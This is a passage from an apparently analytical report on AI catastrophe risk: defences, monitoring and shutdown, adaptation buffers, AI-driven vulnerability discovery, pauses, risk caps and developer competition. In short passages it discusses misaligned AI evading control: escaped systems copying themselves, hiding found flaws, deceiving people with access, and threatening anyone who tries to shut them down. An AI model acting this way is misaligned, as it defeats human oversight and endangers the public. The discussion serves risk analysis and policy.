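Defences matter when a dangerous system gets past the tests and the safe training methods, or when its developer never used them. Garfinkel listed three kinds: countermeasures against particular dangerous capabilities, monitoring, and reliable shutdown. Countermeasures such as patched software, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and stocks of protective equipment make the rest of the world harder to harm. They work against any system that attempts the kind of attack they are designed for, even if its developer ignores every rule. Monitoring and shutdown work only on systems that a cooperative developer or user still controls.

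Most of the evidence on defences comes from efforts to stop human attackers. It is also relevant to unintended catastrophes, because a misaligned system would probably exploit the same software flaws and biological weaknesses.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five stages. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most efforts against the risks of advanced AI act on the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues urge more work on the last three, which they call adaptation. For example, a company worried about fraudulent emails could hide its employees' contact details, train staff to spot the emails, and plant false documents on its servers in case a thief gets in anyway.

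### Monitoring and shutdown

Monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour while people can still stop it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes automated filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, and probes that read its internal activity. Developers can use these tools against both malicious users and misaligned models.

The main limit on defences is how much of the danger they cover. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such a developer permanently loses the ability to monitor copies, ban users or withdraw the model. Suppose 70 percent of the danger comes from systems that developers host themselves, and monitoring stops 90 percent of that, so the hazard rate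 falls by 63 percent. If hosted systems account for only 40 percent of the danger, the same monitoring lowers the hazard rate by 36 percent.

Shutdown depends on monitoring, because people have to know that something is wrong with a system before they can switch it off. In Garfinkel's scenario, they find out too late, when society already relies on the systems, which may be able to carry out threats against anyone who tries to stop them. If an escaped system starts as one copy and doubles every two days, there will be 32 copies after ten days and about 33,000 after thirty. If people took as long to notice it as OpenAI took to uncover its agents' message board, the system would have plenty of time to spread.

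### Why a countermeasure can outlast a constraint

A constraint lowers the hazard rate only while people enforce it, but a countermeasure can keep working after enforcement ends. Suppose that without either, the hazard rate would be 1 percent a month for ten years, which gives a 70 percent probability of catastrophe. A constraint that halves the rate for the first two years and then fails lowers the probability to 66 percent. A countermeasure that takes a year to deploy and then halves the rate for the other nine years lowers it to 48 percent.

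However, the countermeasure does nothing during its first year, so if the worst months fall in that year, the peak is as high as it would have been without it. Countermeasures also need upkeep, because programmers write new flaws into software and protective equipment expires.

### The adaptation buffer

The time available to deploy a countermeasure depends on how fast a capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A capability that only the richest companies have today may run on a gaming computer within a couple of years. Permanently keeping it from everyone else would take more and more surveillance and work less and less well. Toner suggests treating the time before a capability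 spreads as an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what is coming and can prepare for it.

Suppose a defence takes nine months to deploy from the day a capability first appears at the frontier, and open models reach the same level after four. Society is then exposed for five months. Exposure would fall to three months if the defence took two months less to deploy, if the open release came two months later, or if a forecast of the capability let work on the defence start two months early. If the spread of the capability raises the monthly hazard rate by 0.01 until the defence is ready, five months of exposure add 0.05 to the cumulative hazard. If the defence is ready before the open release, the spread does not raise the hazard rate.

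Defences usually arrive gradually. If coverage grows evenly over the nine months, 56 percent of targets are unprotected when the open model appears, and an average of 28 percent are unprotected over the five months of exposure. For attacks that strike at random, that is equivalent to about 1.4 months without any protection. But a capable attacker will look for the unprotected targets, and if one is enough, the equivalent is closer to five months.

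Toner warns that the buffer may not be enough if AI advances very quickly. With the same nine months and four months, a new dangerous capability every six months would leave society exposed for five months out of every six. If a new one appeared every three months, society would always face at least one without a defence, and often two. The people building the defences would also have to work on several at once, which would probably slow them down.

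### How far behind are open models?

The length of the buffer depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has published several estimates of this lag, collected in *Open-weight models*. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general index of capabilities.

The estimated lag is somewhat longer for cyber capabilities. In July 2026, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The two institutes used different tests, so these figures don't show that the lag has grown. AISI cautions that its figure can't be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber capabilities that two closed models made in April 2026.

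If the lag is seven months instead of four, the exposure in the example shrinks from five months to two. So a difference of a few months in the lag can matter as much as making the defence much faster.

### A head start for defenders

Cybersecurity provided a real-world test of the buffer in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was withholding the model from the public because its safeguards were not strong enough. Help Net Security lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. The blogger jyn says Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak, did a lot of good before such capabilities became openly available.

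Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, and the model reported 23,019 possible flaws. People checked 1,752 of the flaws it had rated serious and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious.

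Patching went much more slowly. Maintainers of open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

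The gap between findings and fixes then widened. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings in September, although Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 37,966 findings and 217 recorded fixes by 9 November. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

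These figures probably make the programme look worse than it was. Many findings have not been checked, and some are duplicates or mistakes. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. The count also leaves out flaws that the partners fixed in their own products.

Organisations that control their own code did much better. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in the year to November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025.

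Judging by one test, this buffer lasted about four and a half months, from the start of Glasswing on 7 April until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August (noze, *GLM-5.3*). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai judged the model so capable at hacking that it planned to hold the weights back for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. In the test, which involved turning browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). By that measure, the buffer ended before most of the findings in open-source software had reached anyone who could fix them.

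### Fixes that help attackers

A patch protects only the people who install it, and anyone can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Working out an attack from a patch used to take rare expertise, but AI has made it much easier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working attacks from eight of them.

An open model can also turn published fixes into attacks. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code some time before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours, according to the Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), and Mozilla has since fixed the vulnerability they used. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome,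 even though the researchers spent about $100,000.

Criminals have started to do the same. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation that turns newly released patches into working attacks with no human involved.

Defenders therefore have to deliver fixes within days of publishing them. When attackers began to exploit a flaw in OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, the US government gave its agencies three days to patch it, Hackaday reports. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets some customers install patches written by AI before its engineers finish checking them, according to Help Net Security. This shortens the time those customers are exposed but risks installing a faulty patch.

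### Defences in biology

Biological defences take longer because many are physical. Toner, who stresses that she is not an expert in biosecurity, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding disease monitoring.

A software company can copy a patch to a billion devices at almost no cost, but each mask has to be manufactured. If a country needs 200 million high-quality masks and its factories can make 10 million a month, the stockpile takes 20 months. With a four-month buffer, the country would be exposed for 16 months unless it started early. DNA screening needs less manufacturing, but it has the same weakness as monitoring, because a buyer can use a supplier that doesn't screen.

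Toner thought in 2025 that people could already clearly foresee models that help novices make known pathogens, so work on defences should begin at once. That buffer would have been short, going by the lags above.

Physical defences also have advantages. A mask that filters fine particles works against a new virus as well as an old one. It doesn't show an attacker how to make a better virus, whereas a software patch can show how to attack computers that haven't installed it.

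### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Attackers have traditionally had the advantage in software because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that the industry has so far fought attackers to a draw, but that defenders now have "a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla argues, as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, that attackers benefit from flaws that machines miss but people can find with months of costly effort. If machines can find nearly all flaws cheaply, defenders can remove them first.

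This works only if people can fix flaws as well as find them. Suppose a project has 1,000 serious flaws, its programmers introduce 20 new ones a month, and its volunteers can fix 30 a month. The total falls by ten a month, so it takes more than eight years to reach zero. An AI that finds flaws ten times faster doesn't help if the volunteers already have more reports than they can handle. But doubling repairs to 60 a month would clear the flaws in 25 months.

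Attackers and defenders also seem to find many of the same flaws. Hackaday reports that the OpenSSH team has seen several cases in which AI tools identified a security bug and another researcher then discovered it independently. This overlap makes fixing a known flaw more valuable and delaying the fix more dangerous, because an attacker would probably find the same flaw.

So far, attackers have used only a small fraction of known flaws. Of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 by November, about 200 appeared on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. Defenders can therefore do a lot of good by fixing those first. But the list can't include flaws that attackers are exploiting unnoticed. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix was available, according to Help Net Security.

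Evidence from 2026 suggests that defenders will have the advantage in the long run for well-funded software that updates itself. Software that volunteers maintain, or that organisations are slow to update, has probably become more exposed for now. A misaligned system looking for somewhere to run copies of itself could target this more exposed software.

### Systems far more capable than their defenders

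The adaptation buffer helps against capabilities that have had time to spread. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI systems taking over, where she is much less optimistic that adaptation will help. A dangerous system may be the most advanced one in existence, and then there is no buffer. In the earlier example, society would be exposed for all nine months unless work on the defence had begun before the system existed. Adaptation buffers are therefore better at lowering later peaks, when many people have the capability, than at lowering an early peak inside a leading company.

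Some people hope to use the best available AI to defend against anything weaker. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, but the approach assumes that the defenders have the stronger system and can trust it. If the best system is misaligned, it could find a flaw and not report it.

Countermeasures against known threats also lose value as attackers become more inventive. Suppose the countermeasures stop 99 percent of attacks by known routes and none by new ones. They would then stop about 89 percent of attacks from a system that uses known routes nine times out of ten, but about 50 percent from one that invents a new route half the time.

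More general defences don't rely on predicting the attack. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits layered defences and a change in the browser's architecture with stopping whole classes of attack. Limiting what each program can reach works similarly, because a system that breaks into one part still has to break into the next. A sufficiently capable system might still get around these barriers by persuading or deceiving someone with access.

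### The case for defence-first development

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has called for people to speed up defensive technologies in particular, which he calls "d/acc". This approach is attractive partly because it doesn't require every developer in the world to agree to slow down, and partly because many defences would be useful even if the danger from AI turned out to be small. Better disease monitoring, for example, would also help against natural pandemics.

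*To defend against malicious AI* (2025), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that export controls can't keep up with a technology that is easy to copy. It recommends AI that learns what normal activity looks like so that it can flag and contain attacks. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, similarly expects AI security to become more like fraud prevention than arms control.

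Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and his company used an open model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as criminals can.

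It is also hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, a skill defenders need, but this also made the model better at attacking. Tools for repairing software and delivering updates are harder to turn against their users, and Glasswing was short of this kind of help. A defence-first programme could therefore start by paying maintainers to fix the flaws that AI has already found.

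## Do constraints lower the peak at the price of a longer risky period?

Constraints such as licensing rules, pauses and limits on chips slow or stop the development of dangerous systems. Most postpone the end of the danger, but whether they lengthen the period of high danger depends on how much people learn during the delay.

In Gan's takeoff scenario, pausing development for twelve months at the start while safety research continues as usual, then resuming at the original pace, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Takeoff ends at month 30 instead of month 18, but the peak hazard rate falls from 1.20 to about 0.43 a month. By Gan's equations, the hazard rate is above 0.05 a month for about two and a half months instead of five.

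This pause therefore shortens the risky period if the threshold is 0.05 a month, but lengthens it from 18 months to 30 if the threshold is 0.0005 a month, because even the weakest model in the scenario carries more risk than that. If safety research achieved nothing, the peak would be just as high but come a year later, and the probability of catastrophe would rise slightly, to 76 percent.

A pause stops step risk and gives researchers and defenders time to work, but state risk continues and a lasting solution may arrive later. Constraints differ mainly in their approach to this tradeoff.

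### What each kind of constraint does

| Constraint | Effect on height | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Required safety practices | Lower if the practices work | Longer by the time they take |
| Emergency orders | Lower once the order takes effect | Longer by about the duration of the order |
| Limits on access to chips | Fewer developers reach dangerous levels | Longer for every developer they slow down |
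| International agreements | Lower wherever governments enforce them | Possibly longer by many years |
| Pauses | No step risk during the pause, and less danger afterwards if people learn | Longer by up to the length of the pause |
| Risk ceilings | Never above the cap | Longer by however much time compliance takes |

Required practices can reduce total risk even if nobody learns anything during the delay they cause. If a testing rule lowers the hazard rate by a fifth, total risk falls as long as the rule lengthens the risky period by less than a quarter. Amodei wants the law to impose such practices. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposal that companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and that government agencies or licensed outsiders also test the models.

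He would let the government block releases, training runs and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. The effect of such an order depends on what it covers. Suppose the model in use adds 0.02 a month to the cumulative hazard and work on its successor adds another 0.02. Stopping work on the successor halves the hazard rate. Withdrawing the current model as well brings the rate close to zero, so waiting adds little risk, but customers lose the service.

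Orders are less arbitrary when everyone knows the trigger in advance. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of this scheme. The first relies on public pressure and the second on an agreement between developers. In the third, developers share an auditor and all pause if any model fails. The fourth legally requires testing and pausing.

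Chip limits work more indirectly. Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions can give American companies room to slow down, though they don't slow those companies themselves. If a rival needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, and a chip shortage cuts the rival's speed by a quarter, catching up takes sixteen months.

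### The AI Futures Project's proposals

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options for the American government, from the simplest to the most demanding:

- A temporary pause. Companies could, for example, have to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Capability research would get what is left.
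- A lag on the models that companies use for AI research. They could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A cap on risk, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month, which outside assessors would estimate.

The pause is meant as a stopgap. Companies couldn't train new frontier models, but they could stockpile training data for later and find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

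Requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research means distinguishing it from capability research, and most projects will probably mix the two. The AI Futures Project would have companies publish the code and results of their required safety research, with some exceptions. A company that used this computing power to make its models more capable would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Too much openness could make the research less useful, though, because companies would keep their most advanced methods out of it. The group therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

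The lag slows development most when progress is fastest. It also means the public would probably get each model before the company used it to build the next one.

The cap is aimed most directly at peak risk, but even a strict cap can allow a high total risk. If three companies each ran a risk of 1 percent a month, the probability of catastrophe would be 42 percent over 18 months and 59 percent over 30 months. The AI Futures Project calls the cap "enormously high" compared with American aviation rules, which limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour, but it also thinks the cap might be extremely difficult to meet.

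A cap on risk rewards companies for anything that lowers risk, such as safer but less efficient methods, and doesn't slow them down when they have good evidence of safety. However, it depends on risk estimates that rest on assessors' judgment, and companies would press assessors to find less risk. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. In August, the group considered a cap on risk the ideal system once regulators were ready for it. By December, it argued that risk-based rules were not the right tool for now, and Lifland, who works there, recommended caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

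In the AI Futures Project's larger plan, *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the two countries would agree on a slowdown that each could verify, and companies would publish everything except their models' weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Axios that the delay would give society "more time to prepare".

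The risk of a pause also depends on how capable AI is when the pause begins. Under the plan, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the countries pause in the mid-2030s with AI that already outdoes top human experts. In Gan's scenario, a model at this level would have a state risk of 2.82 a month if nobody knew anything about safety. For a five-year pause to carry a total risk below 5 percent, the state risk would have to stay below about 0.0009 a month, so safety research would have to halve it nearly twelve times before the pause began. The plan allows about a decade for the whole process, but a long pause with very capable models is safe only if most of the safety work is already done.

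*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, another summary of the same interview, reports that the authors give something like this plan a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it happens.

### Amodei's plan for an extra year or two

In September 2026, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-level access, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He did not propose halting training or technical progress.

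Amodei also explained why he had not wanted to slow down earlier. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He thinks this made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them to solve the problems of later models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a lot from today's models about what can go wrong. He thinks safety research has become productive enough to make delay worthwhile, but he doesn't quantify the increase.

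Gan's fitted value for research productivity gives a rough estimate of how much the extra time could reduce risk. A five-month pause at the start of takeoff would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 60 percent, a one-year pause would lower it to 40 percent, and a two-year pause to 18 percent. If research were only half as productive, a two-year pause would lower it to about 41 percent, so roughly the same protection would take twice as long.

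In November, Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposed a speed limit instead. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

The waiting period would probably gain much less than a year. Lifland estimates that, if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, and the fully automated AI researcher by about two months. Both estimates are medians from very wide ranges. Lifland supports the waiting period but believes that making the risk very small would take many years, which the United States can't gain on its own. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly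 safety research can progress.

### Can a regulator promise both a ceiling and a deadline?

Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on risk, which limits the peak, and a deadline, which limits how long the risky period lasts. His ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Under his deadline, the developer must reach each level of capability no more than twelve months later than it would at full speed, because a rival could catch up in about a year. Takeoff can therefore last at most 30 months.

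The final model is the hardest to keep under the ceiling. Without any safety knowledge, its state risk would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months in this scenario, and the whole reduction would take at least 17.2 months. Because Gan assumes diminishing returns, giving safety research twenty times its usual share of computing power would make it only 2.74 times as fast.

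All of this depends on safety productivity, which nobody knows. Let *a* be the true productivity as a fraction of the value Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's estimates. The shortest possible takeoff under the ceiling, T, is then

$$T \ge \frac{17.2}{a}\ \text{months}$$

If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, T is more than 34 months, so the developer breaks either the ceiling or the deadline. Under any rule, the developer can keep both promises only if *a* is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57.

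Even 0.57 may not be enough, because a developer that puts all its computing power into safety research never builds the final model. Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy is meant to do both. The developer does only safety research for a year while capability stands still, then follows its original development path twelve months late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so the same capability research takes one eighth of it instead of half, and the other seven eighths go to safety research.

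At Gan's fitted productivity, this schedule halves the hazard about 9.9 times. It needs about 6.8 halvings, one more than before, because developing at full pace adds a step risk as large as the state risk. The policy therefore achieves both promised results if *a* is at least 0.69. If *a* is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

If research is as productive as Gan's fitted value, this policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent. If productivity is only 0.69, the probability under the policy is 8 percent. That figure is usually compared with the same 75 percent, but the equations give about 88 percent for full-speed development at the lower productivity.

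This level of safety deprives customers of 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The loss seems modest because full service resumes after takeoff, but before then customers get nothing for 30 months. It is hard to see how a company could finance that without public money. Better evidence about safety research would allow the same promises to be kept with a smaller loss of services. If the regulator can be sure that research is at least as productive as Gan's fitted value, the developer can do only safety research for 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its computing power. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of five-year services, though still about half of the services in the first two years, and the remaining risk is 8 percent.

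The promises alone do not keep the risk low. A developer whose hazard rate stayed at the ceiling for the full 30 months would keep both promises and still create a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. The risk is low under learn-then-replay because the hazard rate stays far below the ceiling most of the time and reaches it only at the end. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total directly.

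Gan's result depends on the strong assumptions that the developer obeys the rule, assessors can measure the hazard, computing power keeps growing whatever the regulator does, and the danger ends when takeoff does. Most importantly, it assumes that everything researchers learn from the first model still protects people from the last one. If half of that knowledge faded along the way, learn-then-replay would work only if research were more productive than his fitted value implies.

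### Fixing the height or fixing the length

A ceiling on risk limits the peak but lets the length of the risky period vary. In Gan's scenario, a developer that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling needs 12 months of delay at the fitted research productivity, 25 months if research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

Rules about computing power, by contrast, delay each model by a roughly predictable time, but nobody knows how much safer they make it. This is true, for example, of a rule that a developer must keep 70 percent of its computing power for customers. If safety research achieves nothing, requiring minimum shares of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and requiring a lag on research models raises it by 16.8, because the developer spends longer at each dangerous level.

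To see which rules depend least on luck, Gan tried them under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works:

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Pause with the freed computing power going to safety research | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Lag on research models | 36 points lower to 12 points higher |
| Risk ceiling | 74 points lower to 24 points higher |

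The ceiling has both the best and the worst result. Like the lag, it delays development mostly near the end, when existing models are already very dangerous. Minimum shares and an early pause put computing power into safety research while waiting is still fairly safe, so they help in all ten cases. A regulator who is unsure about safety productivity therefore has a good reason to prefer them. One drawback of constant shares, according to the AI Futures Project, is that they gain time mostly when AI is still too weak to help much with safety research.

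### Would a pause store up computing power for a jump?

Computing power that builds up during a pause, known as a compute overhang, lets the developer advance faster once the pause ends. Researchers then have less time to learn as they go, and hurried development may be more dangerous.

The table uses Gan's equations to estimate the probability of catastrophe after a twelve-month pause at the start of takeoff, compared with 75 percent without a pause. The last column assumes that taking a step twice as fast makes it twice as dangerous. Some figures come from his paper, and the rest are calculated from his equations.

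| Safety research | Original pace afterwards | Catch-up with all the stored computing power | Catch-up, with hurried steps more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the freed computing power during the pause | 15% | 20% | 24% |
| Continues as usual | 40% | 52% | 59% |
| Achieves nothing | 76% | 70% | 78% |

The overhang reduces the pause's benefit, and it matters most when people learned little during the pause. If the freed computing power goes to research, the risk falls to about a third of its original level even in the worst case. If research achieves nothing, catching up can lower the risk to 70 percent, because the developer spends less time at each dangerous level. But it raises the risk to 78 percent if hurried steps are more dangerous.

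A regulator can reduce the overhang by also limiting the pace after the pause. The stored computing power could then serve customers or safety research. The overhang is harder to handle if the pause suddenly collapses, especially after a long international agreement. The AI Futures Project fears that unused computing power could then lead to a very fast takeoff, so its international plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to stop anyone from using the stockpile to race ahead.

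### Would rivals catch up?

If the leader slows down and its rivals don't, the danger may only move to a less careful developer. The AI Futures Project estimates that America's lead over China is four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies partly depend on learning from American models and methods, and a pause would cut off some of that help.

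The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models against theft by a foreign government. If they race to build superhuman AI before they can, China may have it soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the American lead. If China came close, the United States could speed up again.

These replies support a delay of about a year, but not several years. A longer delay needs other countries to cooperate, and governments have so far shown little interest in slowing down. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China.

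Many people inside the AI companies want governments to at least keep open the option of slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees signed a statement asking the American government to help develop the tools for setting the pace of AI research internationally, though they did not ask for a pause. The think tank IFP recommends using the American government's dialogue with China to agree on guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Without such tools, neither country could safely slow down for long, even if its leaders wanted to.

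Verification wouldn't have to be perfect under the AI Futures Project's plan. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a secret project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. A plan that stopped the open projects for good would need better verification, because a secret project would have unlimited time to overtake them.

### What if a pause never ends?

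A temporary pause could become permanent if nobody can prove that it is safe to resume development. Rodriguez and Cox confirm that the AI Futures Project's plan would allow this, since the pause may continue indefinitely if researchers don't learn how to align AI. The alternative is to resume on a fixed date, whether or not researchers are ready. A condition for restarting, as in *Coordinated Pausing*, avoids both outcomes only if researchers can meet it.

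People will also die while superintelligence is delayed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence under human control might cure most of what kills them. He considers only the interests of people alive today. If they can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, launching it immediately increases their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

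That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 percent. Anyone who cares about future generations also has more to lose from a catastrophe than Bostrom's calculation includes.

His model also supports waiting in many cases. If the risk is substantial and safety research is making progress, the best delay is usually a few years, but under ten. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and usually pointless if it is very slow. In the model, waiting forever is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it. The results are therefore a stronger argument against a permanent pause than against the year or two that Amodei wants.

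### The pauses of 2026

Two leading companies held back some of their own work in 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added new safeguards, one of several restrictions it placed on its own work that year.

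Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model had no such trigger. Since October, the company has announced the delay publicly and added a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work are exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time.

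The six-week pretraining delay probably changes the curve very little. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The waiting period would have a larger effect, delaying AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff. The main benefit of the pretraining delay may be the better security and alignment that Anthropic hopes to achieve before training starts.

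Outsiders also have trouble checking what happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows the original date for pretraining and will know when it begins. Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk for investors in its stock market prospectus of 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. But new products arrived throughout the autumn, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and when it is ready to continue. The embedded evaluators who have begun working there could in principle check this, if Anthropic shows them the plans and lets them publish their findings.

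An earlier delay lasted longer. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The delay postponed the risk from public use, but the model already existed, so any danger from using it inside the company remained.

These cases show that a leading company can interrupt its work for weeks and then resume it. Nobody measured whether the interruptions lowered the hazard rate, and they were too short to test whether a company would accept a year's delay.

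No law in force appears to limit the pace of AI development directly, so for now each company sets its own. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require companies to assess and reduce risks, which can slow a release, and American export controls make it harder for China to buy advanced chips. The speed limit is still only a proposal, and the White House Accord that several companies signed in September is voluntary. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments should decide the pace, rather than any one lab.

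## How does competition between developers change the curve?

As long as each company sets its own pace, its choice depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Competitive pressure, which Garfinkel counted among the influences on the height of the curve, affects how much of the available protection developers use. A company that fears losing its lead is more likely to skip tests, which raises the hazard rate even though people know as much about safety as before.

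Competition also makes development faster, which shortens the takeoff period. It therefore raises total risk only if the area under the shorter, higher curve is larger than the area under the longer, lower one.

### Why racing developers go so fast

Gan studies this question in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research throughout takeoff. Safety research always gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. Each developer tries to maximise

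$$U_n = e^{-H}\,e^{-rT_n}\,(B + \Pi p_n)$$

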